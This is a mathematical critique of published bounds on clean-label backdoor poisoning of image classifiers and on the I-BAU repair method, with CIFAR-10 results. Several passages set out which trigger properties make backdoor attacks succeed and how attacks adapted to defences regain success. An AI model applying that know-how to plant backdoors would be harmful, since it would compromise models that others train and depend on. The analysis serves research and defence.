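### The proof, class by class

Let q be the probability that a clean example has the target label, which is 0.1 for CIFAR-10. The clean error splits into two parts:

clean error = q × error on the target class + (1 − q) × error on the other classes.

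The proof discards the poisoned images and uses the remaining training examples. These are all the examples from the other classes, which the attacker leaves unchanged, and about (1 − α)qN untouched examples from the target class.

The proof then has to show that the examples in each group are independent draws from the right distribution. The original N examples were independent draws from 𝒟, so given that an example is a bird, its image is a draw from the distribution of birds, independent of the other examples. The attacker chooses which birds to poison without looking at them, so the remaining birds are still independent draws from that distribution. How the attacker computed the trigger doesn't matter in this step, because the proof has already discarded the poisoned images.

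The standard bound needs a fixed sample size, but the number of birds in a random training set varies. Yu and colleagues therefore randomly subsample each group to half its expected size, which leaves (1 − α)qN/2 examples of the target class and (1 − q)N/2 of the others. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far below its mean, shows that the training set nearly always contains enough examples of each group. The exceptions account for the O(1/N) in the theorem's failure probability. With the class proportions of CIFAR-10 and N = 50,000, they add about 0.0007 to that probability.

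The standard bound now applies to each group. It uses the network's error within the group, but the learner doesn't know which examples belong to the group. The proof replaces the number of mistakes in the group with the number on the whole poisoned set, which is at least as large. If E is the training error, that number is EN, so, apart from the complexity and confidence terms,

error on the target class ≤ EN / ((1 − α)qN/2) = 2E/((1 − α)q),

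error on the other classes ≤ EN / ((1 − q)N/2) = 2E/(1 − q).

Weighting these by q and 1 − q cancels the class proportions. The sum is 2E/(1 − α) + 2E = (4 − 2α)E/(1 − α).

The complexity term comes from the VC dimension of the networks. A network classifies an example correctly when the score of the correct class is higher than every other score, and each comparison between two scores is a two-class network. Combining up to m comparisons multiplies the complexity bound by √m.

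### Why the factor is 4 without any poison

At α = 0, the theorem has a factor of 4 where the standard bound has 1. The difference is unrelated to poisoning. Halving the group sizes doubles the factor, and counting every mistake against both groups doubles it again.

A short derivation, which is not in the paper, avoids both. Let n₁ be the actual number of target-class examples in the training set and n₂ the number of others. Given these counts, the untouched examples in each group are still independent draws, so the standard bound applies to all (1 − α)n₁ and n₂ of them. Let e₁ and e₂ be the network's mistakes in each group. If we weight the two error rates by n₁/N and n₂/N, the training-error part of the bound becomes

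e₁/((1 − α)N) + e₂/N ≤ E/(1 − α).

The actual class proportions differ slightly from q and 1 − q. For N = 50,000, this difference adds at most about 0.006 to the bound, with 95% confidence. The factor 1/(1 − α) is the best possible unless we know where the mistakes are. If all the mistakes are on untouched birds, the clean error is about 1/(1 − α) times the training error, because too few untouched birds remain in the training set.

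| Poisoned fraction of target class, α | Share of CIFAR-10 training set, ρ | Factor in Theorem 4.1 | Factor with exact counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 4.22 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 4.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 8% | 12.00 | 5.00 |

Both factors grow without limit as α approaches 1, where no clean birds remain. The clean error stays bounded, because a network that misclassifies every bird is wrong on only a fraction q of all inputs for that reason. This happened when Turner and colleagues poisoned the whole target class.

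The proof holds only if the attacker chooses images at random. According to *Wicked Oddities*, a paper on selecting images for clean-label attacks, early attacks did choose at random, but some images contribute more than others, and researchers have since proposed several ways to select them. If an attacker poisons the bird images that are hardest to recognise, the unpoisoned ones no longer represent bird images in general.

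The additive bound from the previous section still holds in that case, so the clean error is at most the training error plus ρ, plus complexity and confidence terms. This bound is often tighter even when the attacker does choose at random. At ρ = 1%, the training error plus 0.01 is smaller than 4.22 times the training error whenever the training error exceeds about 0.3%. Theorem 4.1 is tighter only for networks that fit the poisoned set almost perfectly, and only if the complexity terms are negligible.

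### The bound for a network trained on CIFAR-10

When 1% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned, a training error of 0.1% contributes 0.42% to the bound. In the version of the theorem with explicit constants, the confidence term is about 0.018 for ξ = 0.05. A bound with only these two terms would be useful.

The complexity term is far larger. ResNet-18, the network in most of the experiments of Yu and colleagues, has 18 layers (D = 18) and up to 512 channels per layer (W = 512). With m = 10 and N = 50,000, the term is about 145, ignoring its hidden constant, which alone makes the bound vacuous. The term would fall to 1 with about a billion training images and to 0.1 with about 100 billion, roughly two million times the size of CIFAR-10.

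The hidden constant weakens the bound further, because the Rademacher complexities in the explicit version are multiplied by factors that add up to 4 + 4/(1 − α), or 8.4 at α = 0.1. Yu and colleagues also drop logarithmic factors. They cite a result of Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) for a VC dimension of order W²D². But *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* proves that result with an additional factor, the logarithm of the number of weights. A fully connected network 512 units wide and 18 layers deep has nearly 5 million weights, so the logarithm is about 15, and restoring it raises the complexity term from 145 to about 570. A sharper estimate of the VC dimension can't remove this logarithm in general, because the same paper constructs networks whose VC dimension nearly reaches the upper bound.

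Width and depth describe ResNet-18 only roughly, because it is a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. In the version commonly used for CIFAR-10, an early layer has 64 channels at each of 32 × 32 positions, or 65,536 units, so a fully connected network 512 units wide does not contain ResNet-18. If the bound of Bartlett and Harvey's group also held for shared weights, counting ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights instead of its units would make the complexity term about one and a half times larger. Either way, the bound is vacuous by a factor of more than a hundred.

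### How the trigger can raise the bound

The trigger appears nowhere in the theorem. A faint watermark and a large black square give the same bound if the network has the same training error on both poisoned sets. The trigger can therefore affect the bound only by making the poisoned images hard to fit.

This effect has a limit. As the previous section showed, a learner that minimizes training error reaches ρ or less if the class contains a network that classifies every clean image correctly. At ρ = 1%, even the most disruptive trigger adds at most 4.2 percentage points to the first term of the bound. (The companion theorem on attack success, by contrast, places explicit conditions on the trigger.)

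In Appendix B, Yu and colleagues look for conditions under which poison forces a large training error. If the attacker makes images of birds look like trucks but keeps the label "bird", a network that fits the poisoned set must give different labels to nearly identical images. The proof attaches a random sign to each image in a sample from outside the target class, then treats images with one sign as clean trucks and images with the other as poisoned birds. If the networks could fit almost every poisoned training set, they could match almost every pattern of signs, so their Rademacher complexity would be close to 1/2, the maximum for error indicators. Networks with a much lower complexity must therefore make training errors.

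The idea is sound, but the formal result (Proposition B.2) has two serious problems. When the failure terms are negligible, the printed lower bound on the training error is close to 1/(2α) − V, where V is an upper limit on the complexity. At α = 0.1 this is at least 4.5, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. The proof divides by α where the lemma it relies on multiplies by α. Redoing the last step with the lemma as stated gives about α/2 − V, which is a possible value.

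The other problem is that the proposition guarantees the large training error only with some probability δ (here δ is not the trigger), and its assumptions require δ < αqᴺ, which is less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ for CIFAR-10. The result therefore does not establish that poison ever forces a large training error in practice. Yu and colleagues say that the proposition's conditions fail when the trigger is small or the network is expressive, and both were true in their experiments.

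### Whether 1/√N is the best possible rate

Yu and colleagues argue in Appendix C that the dependence on N cannot be improved. If two classes, labelled 0 and 1, are equally common, a network that always answers 0 has a population error of exactly 1/2, and its training error is the fraction of training examples labelled 1. That fraction behaves like the share of heads in N coin tosses, which typically differs from 1/2 by about 1/(2√N), or 0.002 for N = 50,000. They show that the probability of a gap smaller than c/Nᵏ tends to zero for any k above 1/2. A general bound on the generalization gap therefore can't shrink faster than 1/√N.

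They extend this conclusion to Theorem 4.1 because its proof uses the standard bound. But Theorem 4.1 multiplies the training error by at least 4, which gives about 2 for the constant network, far above its true error of 1/2. The bound therefore holds in this example without the 1/√N terms, so the example does not show that the theorem needs them. Classical results that allow a factor above 1 on the training error achieve a remainder of order 1/N, up to logarithms and a constant that depends on the class. That would not help at N = 50,000, because the VC dimension of the network considered above is in the tens of millions or more.

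### Measured clean accuracy

In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images with their own attack, which changed no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They averaged the results over three runs. ResNet-18 classified 93% of clean test images correctly after training on clean data and 91% after training on poisoned data. Accuracy fell from 92% to 91% for VGG16 and from 94% to 92% for WRN34-10.

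A clean error of 9% is far below a bound in the hundreds. It is unclear how much of ResNet-18's two-point drop in accuracy the poison caused. With 2% of the images poisoned instead of 1%, accuracy was 93%, the same as for clean training. Across twelve combinations of poisoning rate and trigger strength, accuracy varied between 90% and 93% with no steady trend.

In Appendix F.7, Yu and colleagues tested the theorem more directly, with much more poison. They poisoned 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 of the 5,000 images in the target class, so α ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. They used three kinds of trigger (a fixed pattern of random noise, a blend with an image from another class, and their own attack), each at three strengths. ResNet-18's accuracy was between 90% and 92% with 1,000 poisoned images, depending on the trigger, and between 88% and 90% with 4,000. Accuracy fell most, by four points, with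 the strongest blend.

These results agree with the theorem in direction. More poison meant lower accuracy, and at a given amount of poison, the nine triggers gave accuracies within three points of each other. But the results are a weak test of the theorem's formula, because its factor rises from 4.5 to 12 between α = 0.2 and α = 0.8, while the average clean error rose only from about 8.6% to 10.6%. An upper bound can be correct and still grow much faster than the error it limits. The appendix doesn't report training errors, so we can't tell how much of the clean error the first term would account for.

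Most of the lost accuracy was also outside the target class, the only class that α affects in the proof. Averaged over the nine triggers, accuracy on the target class fell by about 3.3 points as the number of poisoned images rose from 1,000 to 4,000. Since that class makes up a tenth of the test set, its decline explains only about 0.3 of the two-point fall in overall accuracy. The rest came from the nine classes whose images the attacker did not alter.

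The same effect is clearer on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Poisoning 0.8% of its training set means poisoning 80% of one class. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76% to 72%, although misclassifying the entire target class would have lowered it by at most one point. With a weaker trigger and less poison, the attack success rate was 4%, yet accuracy was 71%. The drop in accuracy therefore did not depend on the backdoor working, and the factor in Theorem 4.1 doesn't explain it.

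The same factor appears in a later bound by Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*. They consider a learner who adds images from a generative model to a small set of photographs, and an attacker who poisons only the generated images. Their bound on clean error multiplies the sum of a surrogate network's error on the poisoned set and an approximation term by (4 − 2α)/(1 − α). In their experiments α was 20%, which makes the factor 4.5, and the learner added four generated images for each photograph. If all of a network's mistakes were on the photographs, its error on photographs would be five times its training error. A factor of 4.5 is therefore justified only if the generated images resemble new photographs closely enough, and Xiang and colleagues note elsewhere that generated images may follow a different distribution.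 In their experiments, the attack changed clean accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points on each of six datasets.

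## A bound on attack success after clean-label poisoning

After clean-label poisoning, the only training images with the trigger are birds, but the attacker needs the network to classify trucks and frogs with the trigger as birds. Fitting the poisoned examples is therefore much weaker evidence that the attack works than it is under label-changing poisoning.

Two networks can both fit the whole poisoned training set, however large it is, and still classify triggered images differently. One classifies every image correctly, with or without the trigger, while the other classifies clean images correctly but labels every triggered image "bird". If we count triggered birds as successes, as Yu and colleagues do, the attack fails on 90% of triggered CIFAR-10 images for the first network and on none for the second. If a hypothesis class contains both networks, any valid upper bound on the failure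 rate that depends only on training error, complexity and sample size must be at least 0.9. A useful theorem has to assume something about the trigger or the trained network, and Theorem 4.5 of Yu and colleagues makes three such assumptions.

### The three conditions

Let F be the network trained on the poisoned set and G a network trained on the clean version of the same data. Both output a probability for each class, and F_t(z) and G_t(z) are the probabilities they give to the target label t on an input z. The trigger P(x) can also be used as an input without the photograph x.

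- **The trigger misleads the clean network.** On triggered images of the target class, G_t(x + P(x)) is at most ε on average.
- **Triggers have similar distributions across classes.** For every set A of possible triggers, the probability that P(x) falls in A when x comes from another class is at most λ times the probability when x comes from the target class. The constant λ is at least 1.
- **Poisoning changes the response to the trigger alone about as much as the response to the triggered image.** Let d(z) = F_t(z) − G_t(z). The average of |d(P(x)) − d(x + P(x))| over clean images x is at most τ.

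The first condition excludes the naive attack by Turner and colleagues, which stamped the trigger on images of easily recognisable birds. A clean network still recognises those birds, so ε is close to 1. The second condition holds with λ = 1 if all images receive the same trigger. Only the third condition concerns the poisoned network.

With probability at least 1 − ξ − O(1/N), the three conditions imply

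attack failure rate ≤ λ · O( (training loss + complexity)/α + √(ln(1/ξ)/(Nα)) + ε + τ + (λ − 1)/λ ).

The training loss here is the average cross-entropy on the poisoned set. An example's cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the example's label. The complexity is the Rademacher complexity of the probabilities the networks can output, measured on N examples of the target class.

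In the paper's main text, the square root in this formula also covers ε, τ and the last term. In the Appendix D proof, it covers only the confidence term, both in the general theorem and in the final line with explicit constants. The main-text version is looser where the bound is informative. For example, if ε and τ add up to 0.01, they contribute about 0.01 to the appendix bound and up to 0.1 to the main-text bound, before constants.

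Yu and colleagues point out that replacing the third condition with the assumption that F and G are nearly equal would make τ small but would not give a useful bound. By the first condition, G misclassifies triggered birds, so a network close to G would too. It would then fit the poisoned examples badly, and its high training loss would make the bound large.

### From triggered birds to triggered trucks

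The proof starts with bird images that carry the trigger because the training set contains a sample of them. If F fits the poisoned examples, F_t(x + P(x)) averages at least 1 − Q over new images of this kind, where Q collects the terms for training loss, complexity and confidence. On the same images, G_t averages at most ε. The difference d therefore averages at least 1 − Q − ε. When Q and ε are small, nearly all of F's confidence in the label "bird" comes from the poisoning.

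The next step replaces each photograph with its trigger added, x + P(x), by the trigger alone, P(x). By the third condition, this changes d by at most τ on average over all images. Birds make up a fraction q of the images, so the average change among birds is at most τ/q. Therefore d(P(x)) averages at least 1 − Q − ε − τ/q over the triggers of birds.

Without the photographs, birds and trucks can differ only in their triggers. Since 1 − d is never negative, the second condition implies that the average of 1 − d over the triggers of other classes is at most λ times its average over the triggers of birds. The average of d(P(x)) over the other classes is therefore at least 1 − λ(Q + ε + τ/q).

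Adding the photographs back costs another τ. Because G_t is never negative, F_t is at least as large as d, so F_t(x + P(x)) averages at least 1 − λ(Q + ε + τ/q) − τ over all triggered images. When F does not predict the target label, F_t is at most 1/2, so the attack failure rate is at most twice the average of 1 − F_t:

attack failure rate ≤ 2λ(Q + ε + τ/q) + 2τ.

Yu and colleagues' version of the bound has an extra term, 2(λ − 1)q, because one step of the proof rounds a weight of 1 − q up to 1. Keeping the exact weight removes this term.

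Only the bound on Q is probabilistic, and it holds simultaneously for every network of the given size. F and G may therefore depend on the training data, but the trigger must not, as in the label-changing case. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues computed triggers from a random half of the training set. They omit the proof of the bound on Q because it resembles a step in their clean-error theorem, but that theorem discards the poisoned images, which this one relies on.

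### How small each term must be

With explicit constants,

Q = (2 × training loss + 4 × complexity)/(αq) + √(ln(2/ξ)/(Nαq)).

The product αq is ρ, and the bound divides by it because all of the training loss might fall on the poisoned examples, as in the mixture bound for label-changing poisoning. At ρ = 1%, the bound on the attack failure rate includes a term equal to 400 times the training loss, so an average loss of 0.0025 is enough to make the bound vacuous. Someone who knew the average loss on the poisoned examples could replace this term with four times that average.

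Training error cannot replace the loss in this proof, because the proof needs F_t to be close to 1 on triggered birds. With ten classes, a network can classify every poisoned bird correctly while giving the label "bird" a probability only slightly above 10%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the network must learn the poisoned data very well, not just classify it correctly.

The proof would also work with 1 − p in place of −ln p, and the bound would be tighter. Suppose the network assigns a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ to the correct label of one training image, giving a cross-entropy of 25. In a set of 50,000 images, this image alone adds 0.2 to the bound, compared with 0.008 if the proof used 1 − p.

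At ρ = 1% and 95% confidence, the confidence term contributes 0.17 to the bound, so the theorem could guarantee an attack success rate of only 83% even if every other term were zero. At the poisoning rate in *Narcissus*, equivalent to 25 CIFAR-10 images, the confidence term is 0.77 and the factor on the training loss is 8,000. The theorem also assumes that the attacker uses the same trigger in training and at test time, whereas Narcissus magnifies its trigger at test time. When Yu and colleagues held the test-time trigger to the 16/255 limit at ρ = 1%, Narcissus had an attack success rate of 50%, compared with 92% in its own setting.

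The complexity term is much worse. Appendix D.3 bounds the complexity by a constant times WD·ln(ADmn)/√N, where n is the number of pixel values and A limits the total size of the weights. For a network with width W = 512 and depth D = 18, this bound is more than 500 at N = 50,000, even with A = 1 and the constant ignored. The true complexity can't exceed 1/2, so the estimate is vacuous, and the theorem multiplies it by 8/ρ, or 800.

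The O notation also hides how strict the third condition is. With ten equal classes and λ = 1, the explicit bound contains 22τ, so τ must be below 0.045. A small example, not from the paper, shows that the bound needs the factor 1/q that makes this condition so strict. Suppose all images receive the same trigger. The clean network never labels a triggered image "bird", and the poisoned network agrees with it on every input except triggered birds, which it classifies correctly. Then d is 1 on triggered birds and 0 on all other triggered images and on the trigger alone. The poisoned network fits its training set, ε is 0 and τ is 0.1, yet the attack fails on every image outside the target class.

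### Why a shortcut might make τ small

Yu and colleagues argue in Proposition 4.10 that the third condition holds if the trigger is a "shortcut". The trigger is a shortcut if, once it is added to the birds that the attacker picked for poisoning, some linear function of the pixels separates those birds from all other training images. Without the trigger, in general no linear function does so, because the attacker picked the birds at random.

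The idea is simplest when d is a linear function that gives the picked birds a score near 1 after stamping and all other images a score near 0. Before stamping, the two groups were not separable, so at least one picked bird must have had a score near 0, which the trigger raised to nearly 1. A linear function adds the contributions of the photograph and the trigger, so the trigger alone must contribute nearly 1. If the triggers of other images are similar, they contribute about as much. The response to a trigger alone then nearly equals the response to a triggered image, and τ is small.

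Deep networks do not add up contributions in this way, so the exact version of the proposition, in Appendix E, assumes that the differences between poisoned and clean networks form a "simple feature recognition space". In such a space, any function that uses a shortcut to separate the two groups must also respond to the shortcut alone, and adding the shortcut to any image must raise the output by a similar amount. This is close to assuming the third condition itself. Yu and colleagues prove this property for linear functions with unit weight vectors and no constant term, and for certain increasing functions of them, but not for differences between deep networks, where Theorem 4.5 needs it.

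The bound is also vacuous on CIFAR-10. The limit on τ in the exact version includes the term 16√(ln(1/ξ)/(Nα)), which is 0.39 with α = 10% and 95% confidence. Theorem 4.5 multiplies this term by 22, giving about 8.6, but an attack success rate can't exceed 1. The training set would need about 3.7 million images to bring this term alone below 1.

### Testing the conditions on CIFAR-10

Yu and colleagues tested the theorem by comparing triggers that satisfy its conditions to different degrees. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, trained ResNet-18, and measured proxies for two of the conditions. For the first condition, they took the average loss of a clean network on triggered test images, which is high if the trigger misleads the network. For the third, they trained a two-layer network to tell triggered images from clean ones and recorded its loss. This separation loss is low if the trigger is a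 shortcut and about 1.39 if the network guesses at random.

Random noise and universal noise are each a single pattern shared by all images, and universal noise is also designed to mislead a clean network. Adversarial noise is designed separately for each image to mislead a clean network. Shortcut noise makes triggered images easy to tell apart from clean ones, and the combined trigger of Yu and colleagues has both properties. Each size in the table is the maximum change to any pixel value.

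| Trigger | Size | Loss of clean network | Separation loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 16/255 | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Adversarial noise | 16/255 | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% |
| Shortcut noise | 16/255 | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% |
| Universal noise | 16/255 | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% |
| Combined | 16/255 | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% |
| Random noise | 32/255 | 6.28 | 0.0001 | 99% |
| Adversarial noise | 32/255 | 16.38 | 0.35 | 80% |
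| Shortcut noise | 32/255 | 4.22 | 0.00001 | 93% |
| Universal noise | 32/255 | 15.45 | 0.0001 | 92% |
| Combined | 32/255 | 14.65 | 0.0001 | 99% |

A success rate of 12% is close to no effect, since a network that ignores the trigger already gets about 10%. At 16/255, adversarial noise misleads the clean network but is hardly a shortcut, and shortcut noise has the opposite problem. Neither gets above 30%, while the combined trigger reaches 93%. Random noise at 32/255 also succeeds, and it has a low separation loss and nearly the same clean-network loss as the combined trigger at 16/255. This is good evidence that misleading the clean network and being a shortcut matter together.

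The evidence at 32/255 is less clear because a larger trigger improves both proxies. Random noise does as well as the combined trigger at this size. Adversarial noise succeeds on 80% of images, although its triggers differ greatly between images and its separation loss is the highest at this size. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that strength on the other two measures can make up for poor similarity. The conditions may be sufficient for a successful attack but do not appear to be necessary.

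The proxies are also only loosely related to the conditions. A high average loss on triggered birds is necessary for a small ε but doesn't guarantee one. If a clean network recognises half of the triggered birds with near certainty and has a loss of 13 on the rest, its average loss is 6.5 but ε is about 0.5. The measured loss also averages over all classes, whereas ε concerns only the target class.

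Yu and colleagues did not measure λ. For random and universal noise, λ is exactly 1. For the shortcut and combined triggers, they argue that λ is close to 1 because the triggers of different images are at least partly similar. But the second condition compares probabilities, so similar triggers can still violate it. If every trigger made for a truck differs even slightly from every trigger made for a bird, the set of truck triggers has probability zero among bird triggers, and no finite λ satisfies the condition. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the theorem applies to the most successful trigger at 16/255.

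The mismatch is more serious for τ because τ, unlike the separation loss, depends on the poisoned network. The same adversarial noise at 16/255, which has a separation loss of 1.27, succeeded on 22% of images against ResNet-18 and 44% against VGG16.

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to measuring τ. Yu and colleagues gave the poisoned networks the triggers without the photographs. At a trigger size of 8/255 and ρ = 1%, ResNet-18 assigned the target label to 92% of these inputs, but the attack success rate on triggered images was only 33%. At 16/255, the figures were 100% and 93%. They explain that the prediction depends on whether the photograph's features or the trigger's are stronger. The final step of the proof, which adds the photographs back, therefore seems to fail for the smaller trigger. The exact value of τ also depends on how the clean network responds to the same inputs,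 which they did not report.

Measuring τ properly requires running the poisoned network on triggered images from every class. Anyone who can do that can measure the attack success rate directly by counting how many of those images receive the target label. The third condition helps explain why an attack works, but checking it takes at least as much data as testing the attack.

### Attackers, defenders and the training process

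With an upper bound on the attack failure rate, an attacker can be confident that the attack will work. A defender needs an upper bound on attack success, which Theorem 4.5 doesn't provide. If one of the theorem's conditions were broken, the guarantee would no longer hold, but the attack could still succeed, as the 80% success of adversarial noise suggests. The attacker can also choose a trigger that meets the conditions, and the defender usually doesn't know what it is. Even for attackers, the theorem is mainly a guide to design, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had already shown that adversarial and shortcut triggers work.

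The theorem also does not predict how well the attack works against defences. Yu and colleagues tested their combined trigger at 16/255 against defences. Without any defence, it had succeeded on 93% of images against a ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 91%.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training with noisy, privacy-preserving updates | 12% | 77% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 13% | 89% |
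| Adversarial training | 15% | 83% |
| Filtering out high frequencies | 28% | 88% |
| Scale-Up, a detection method | 32% | 80% |
| Data augmentation | 40% | 91% |

Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images, more than halved the attack success rate without reducing accuracy. Fine-tuning lowered the rate almost to the 10% floor, but it requires clean data. Seven other clean-label attacks were no more successful overall, with success rates between 9% and 37% under the same defences.

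These results do not contradict the theorem. Adversarial training, data augmentation and noisy updates change how the learner trains F, but they leave the trigger and the clean network G, and so ε and λ, unchanged. The bound can reflect the weaker attack only if the training loss or τ rises, and both are known only after training. Theorem 4.5 has no term for the training procedure, so it can't show in advance which procedure will raise either one.

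When Yu and colleagues adapted the attack to four of the defences, its success rate recovered to 34% against adversarial training, 52% against noisy updates, 62% against frequency filtering and 66% against data augmentation. They acknowledge that their bounds do not account for the training process. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) studies why backdoors form in convolutional networks, but the poisoning it considers changes the labels.

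## One shared trigger: how its size enters a bound for a repaired model

Zeng and colleagues derived upper bounds on how often an attack can succeed when a defender receives a poisoned network and has n clean examples, too few to train an accurate network from scratch. Their method, Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU), retrains the network to label images correctly when they all carry the same trigger, which can be any trigger of length at most C_δ.

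### How the repair works

I-BAU starts from the poisoned weights and looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C_δ of (1/n) · ∑ᵢ loss(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ].

The inner maximum is the most damage a single trigger can do when the defender adds it to all n clean images. In the outer minimum, the defender changes the weights to reduce that damage. The defender doesn't know the target label, so they search for a trigger that raises the loss on the correct label instead of one that steers images towards a particular class. The same formula therefore covers an attacker who plants several triggers with different target labels.

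The relevant error is misclassifying a triggered input relative to its true label. Every successful attack on an image from outside the target class is such an error. With ten equally common classes, 90% of images come from outside the target class, so if the error rate on triggered inputs is e, the attack succeeds on at most e/0.9 of those images.

Finding the worst trigger is difficult. Zeng and colleagues first tried alternating between an existing algorithm for universal perturbations (single patterns that fool a network on most images) and ordinary training on the perturbed images. Over 20 runs, attack success fell erratically and varied greatly from run to run. In each round, I-BAU instead starts from a zero trigger, improves it by a few gradient steps, and then updates the weights using a gradient that includes both their direct effect on the loss and their indirect effect through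 the trigger that the search finds. The indirect effect would vanish if the search reached an exact maximum inside the length limit, so it matters only because the search stops early.

### The bound for linear models

Let the weight vector have length at most C_θ and each clean input length at most χ. Theorem 2 of Zeng and colleagues gives, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the clean sample,

error on triggered inputs ≤ training margin loss on triggered inputs + 2C_θ(χ + C_δ)/√n + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/2n).

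The proof repeats the earlier calculation for linear functions with xᵢ + δ in place of xᵢ. For given random signs, the best weight vector has length C_θ and points along

∑ᵢ σᵢ(xᵢ + δ) = ∑ᵢ σᵢxᵢ + δ · ∑ᵢ σᵢ.

The first sum on the right has an average length of at most χ√n. In the second, the trigger is a common factor multiplying a sum of n random signs. Most of the signs cancel, so their sum has an average size of at most √n, and the second sum has an average length of at most C_δ√n. Adding the two bounds and multiplying by C_θ/n gives C_θ(χ + C_δ)/√n. The cancellation depends on the trigger being shared, because perturbations chosen separately for each input could be matched to the signs so that the terms don't cancel.

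The calculation proves slightly more than the theorem states. It gives the same bound if we pick the worst δ after seeing the signs, so the complexity term covers every trigger within the length limit at once. The result therefore holds even if the attacker chooses the trigger after seeing the clean sample.

However, the printed bound lacks a factor of 1/γ. The proof bounds the complexity of the scores ⟨θ, x + δ⟩ but omits the step from scores to margin losses, which brings in that factor for two classes. Zeng and colleagues include this step in their proof for networks, where they note that the loss changes by at most 2/γ times the change in the scores. For two classes, the corrected linear term is

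2C_θ(χ + C_δ)/(γ√n).

Rescaling shows that the printed version cannot be right for small γ. Dividing the weights, C_θ and γ by 1,000 leaves every prediction and margin loss unchanged but makes the printed complexity term 1,000 times smaller, and repeating the division brings the term as close to zero as we like. If 100 images have coin-toss labels and no trigger, a linear model with 3,072 weights can in general fit all 100 labels, so its training margin loss is zero for a small enough γ. With 95% confidence, the printed bound then limits the error to about 0.37, but no model can predict new coin tosses with an error below 0.5.

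The printed term is correct for two classes when γ is at least 1. For m classes, Bartlett and colleagues note that earlier analyses treating each class's score separately add a factor of √m, which is about 3.2 for CIFAR-10.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, so its length is at most √3072, or 55.4. With C_θ = 1, γ = 1 and C_δ = 10, the limit that Zeng and colleagues use in their main experiments, the complexity term is

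- 2 × 65.4/√5,000 = 1.85 for n = 5,000,
- 2 × 65.4/√100 = 13.1 for n = 100.

Both values make the bound vacuous. The trigger accounts for only 15% of each, and without it the term at n = 5,000 would still be 1.57. With the trigger included, it would take about 17,100 clean images to bring the term down to 1.

The trigger's length has a much stronger effect on the training margin loss. If the weight vector has length 1, a trigger of length 10 can shift every score by 10 in either direction. The worst-case margin loss at γ = 1 is then zero only if every clean image lies at least 11 from the decision boundary, compared with 1 without a trigger.

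### Writing the trigger into the first weight matrix

Theorem 3 adapts the spectral-norm bound of Bartlett and colleagues to triggered inputs. With the spectral norms sᵢ, stretch factors κᵢ and largest dimension W as before, the complexity term is

48 ln(n) · (‖X‖ + √n) · √(ln(2W(W + n))) / (γn) × (∏ᵢ κᵢsᵢ) × ( ∑ᵢ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

For every layer after the first, aᵢ limits the sum of the lengths of the units' weight vectors. The first layer needs a larger constant because the trigger enters there.

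The 2017 proof covers the possible outputs of a layer by treating them as a known data matrix multiplied by an unknown weight matrix. Let X contain one clean image per row, let A₁ contain one column per unit of the first layer, and let Δ consist of n copies of the trigger, one per row. The first layer then computes (X + Δ)A₁, in which the data are no longer fully known. Zeng and colleagues move the unknown part into the weights:

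(X + Δ)A₁ = [X I] × [A₁ ; ΔA₁].

Here I is the n × n identity matrix, and the semicolon means the second block is below the first. The data matrix [X I] is known. The trigger now appears only in n extra rows of the weight matrix, which are all equal because every image carries the same trigger.

Each column of the enlarged matrix contains n copies of one number, the trigger's contribution to that unit. This number is at most C_δ times the length of the unit's weight vector, and repeating it n times multiplies the length of that part of the column by √n. If a₀ is the original limit on the sum of the column lengths and m₁ the number of units, Zeng and colleagues obtain the new limit

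a₁ = a₀(1 + m₁√n · C_δ).

### The printed network bound does not shrink

Zeng and colleagues conclude from Theorem 3 that generalization improves as n grows, but the √n inside a₁ contradicts this. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, holds the network's norms, γ and C_δ fixed.

1. Since ‖X‖ is not negative, (‖X‖ + √n)/n ≥ 1/√n.
2. The sum over layers is at least as large as its first term, so ( ∑ᵢ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2) ≥ a₁/s₁.
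3. Dropping the 1 in the definition of a₁ gives a₁ ≥ a₀m₁√n · C_δ.
4. Multiplying these together, the factors 1/√n and √n cancel, and the complexity term is at least

48 ln(n) · √(ln(2W(W + n))) × (∏ᵢ κᵢsᵢ) · a₀m₁C_δ/(γs₁).

This lower limit still depends on n, but only through logarithms that increase with n. With W = 3,072, it is about 40% higher at n = 5,000 than at n = 500. For any γ small enough to leave at least one triggered training image with zero margin loss, it exceeds 180 at n = 5,000 and C_δ = 10, even if the first layer has a single unit.

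The cause is the proof, not the problem itself. Zeng and colleagues store the same row n times, and one copy is enough. Let **1** be a column of n ones and c any positive number. Then

(X + Δ)A₁ = [X c**1**] × [A₁ ; δᵀA₁/c],

where δᵀA₁ is the trigger's contribution to every unit. The length of the new data matrix is at most √n · √(χ² + c²), and the sum of the column lengths of the new weight matrix is at most a₀√(1 + C_δ²/c²). The factor m₁ is unnecessary because a₀ already adds up the units. Choosing c² = χC_δ makes the product of these two limits exactly a₀(χ + C_δ)√n.

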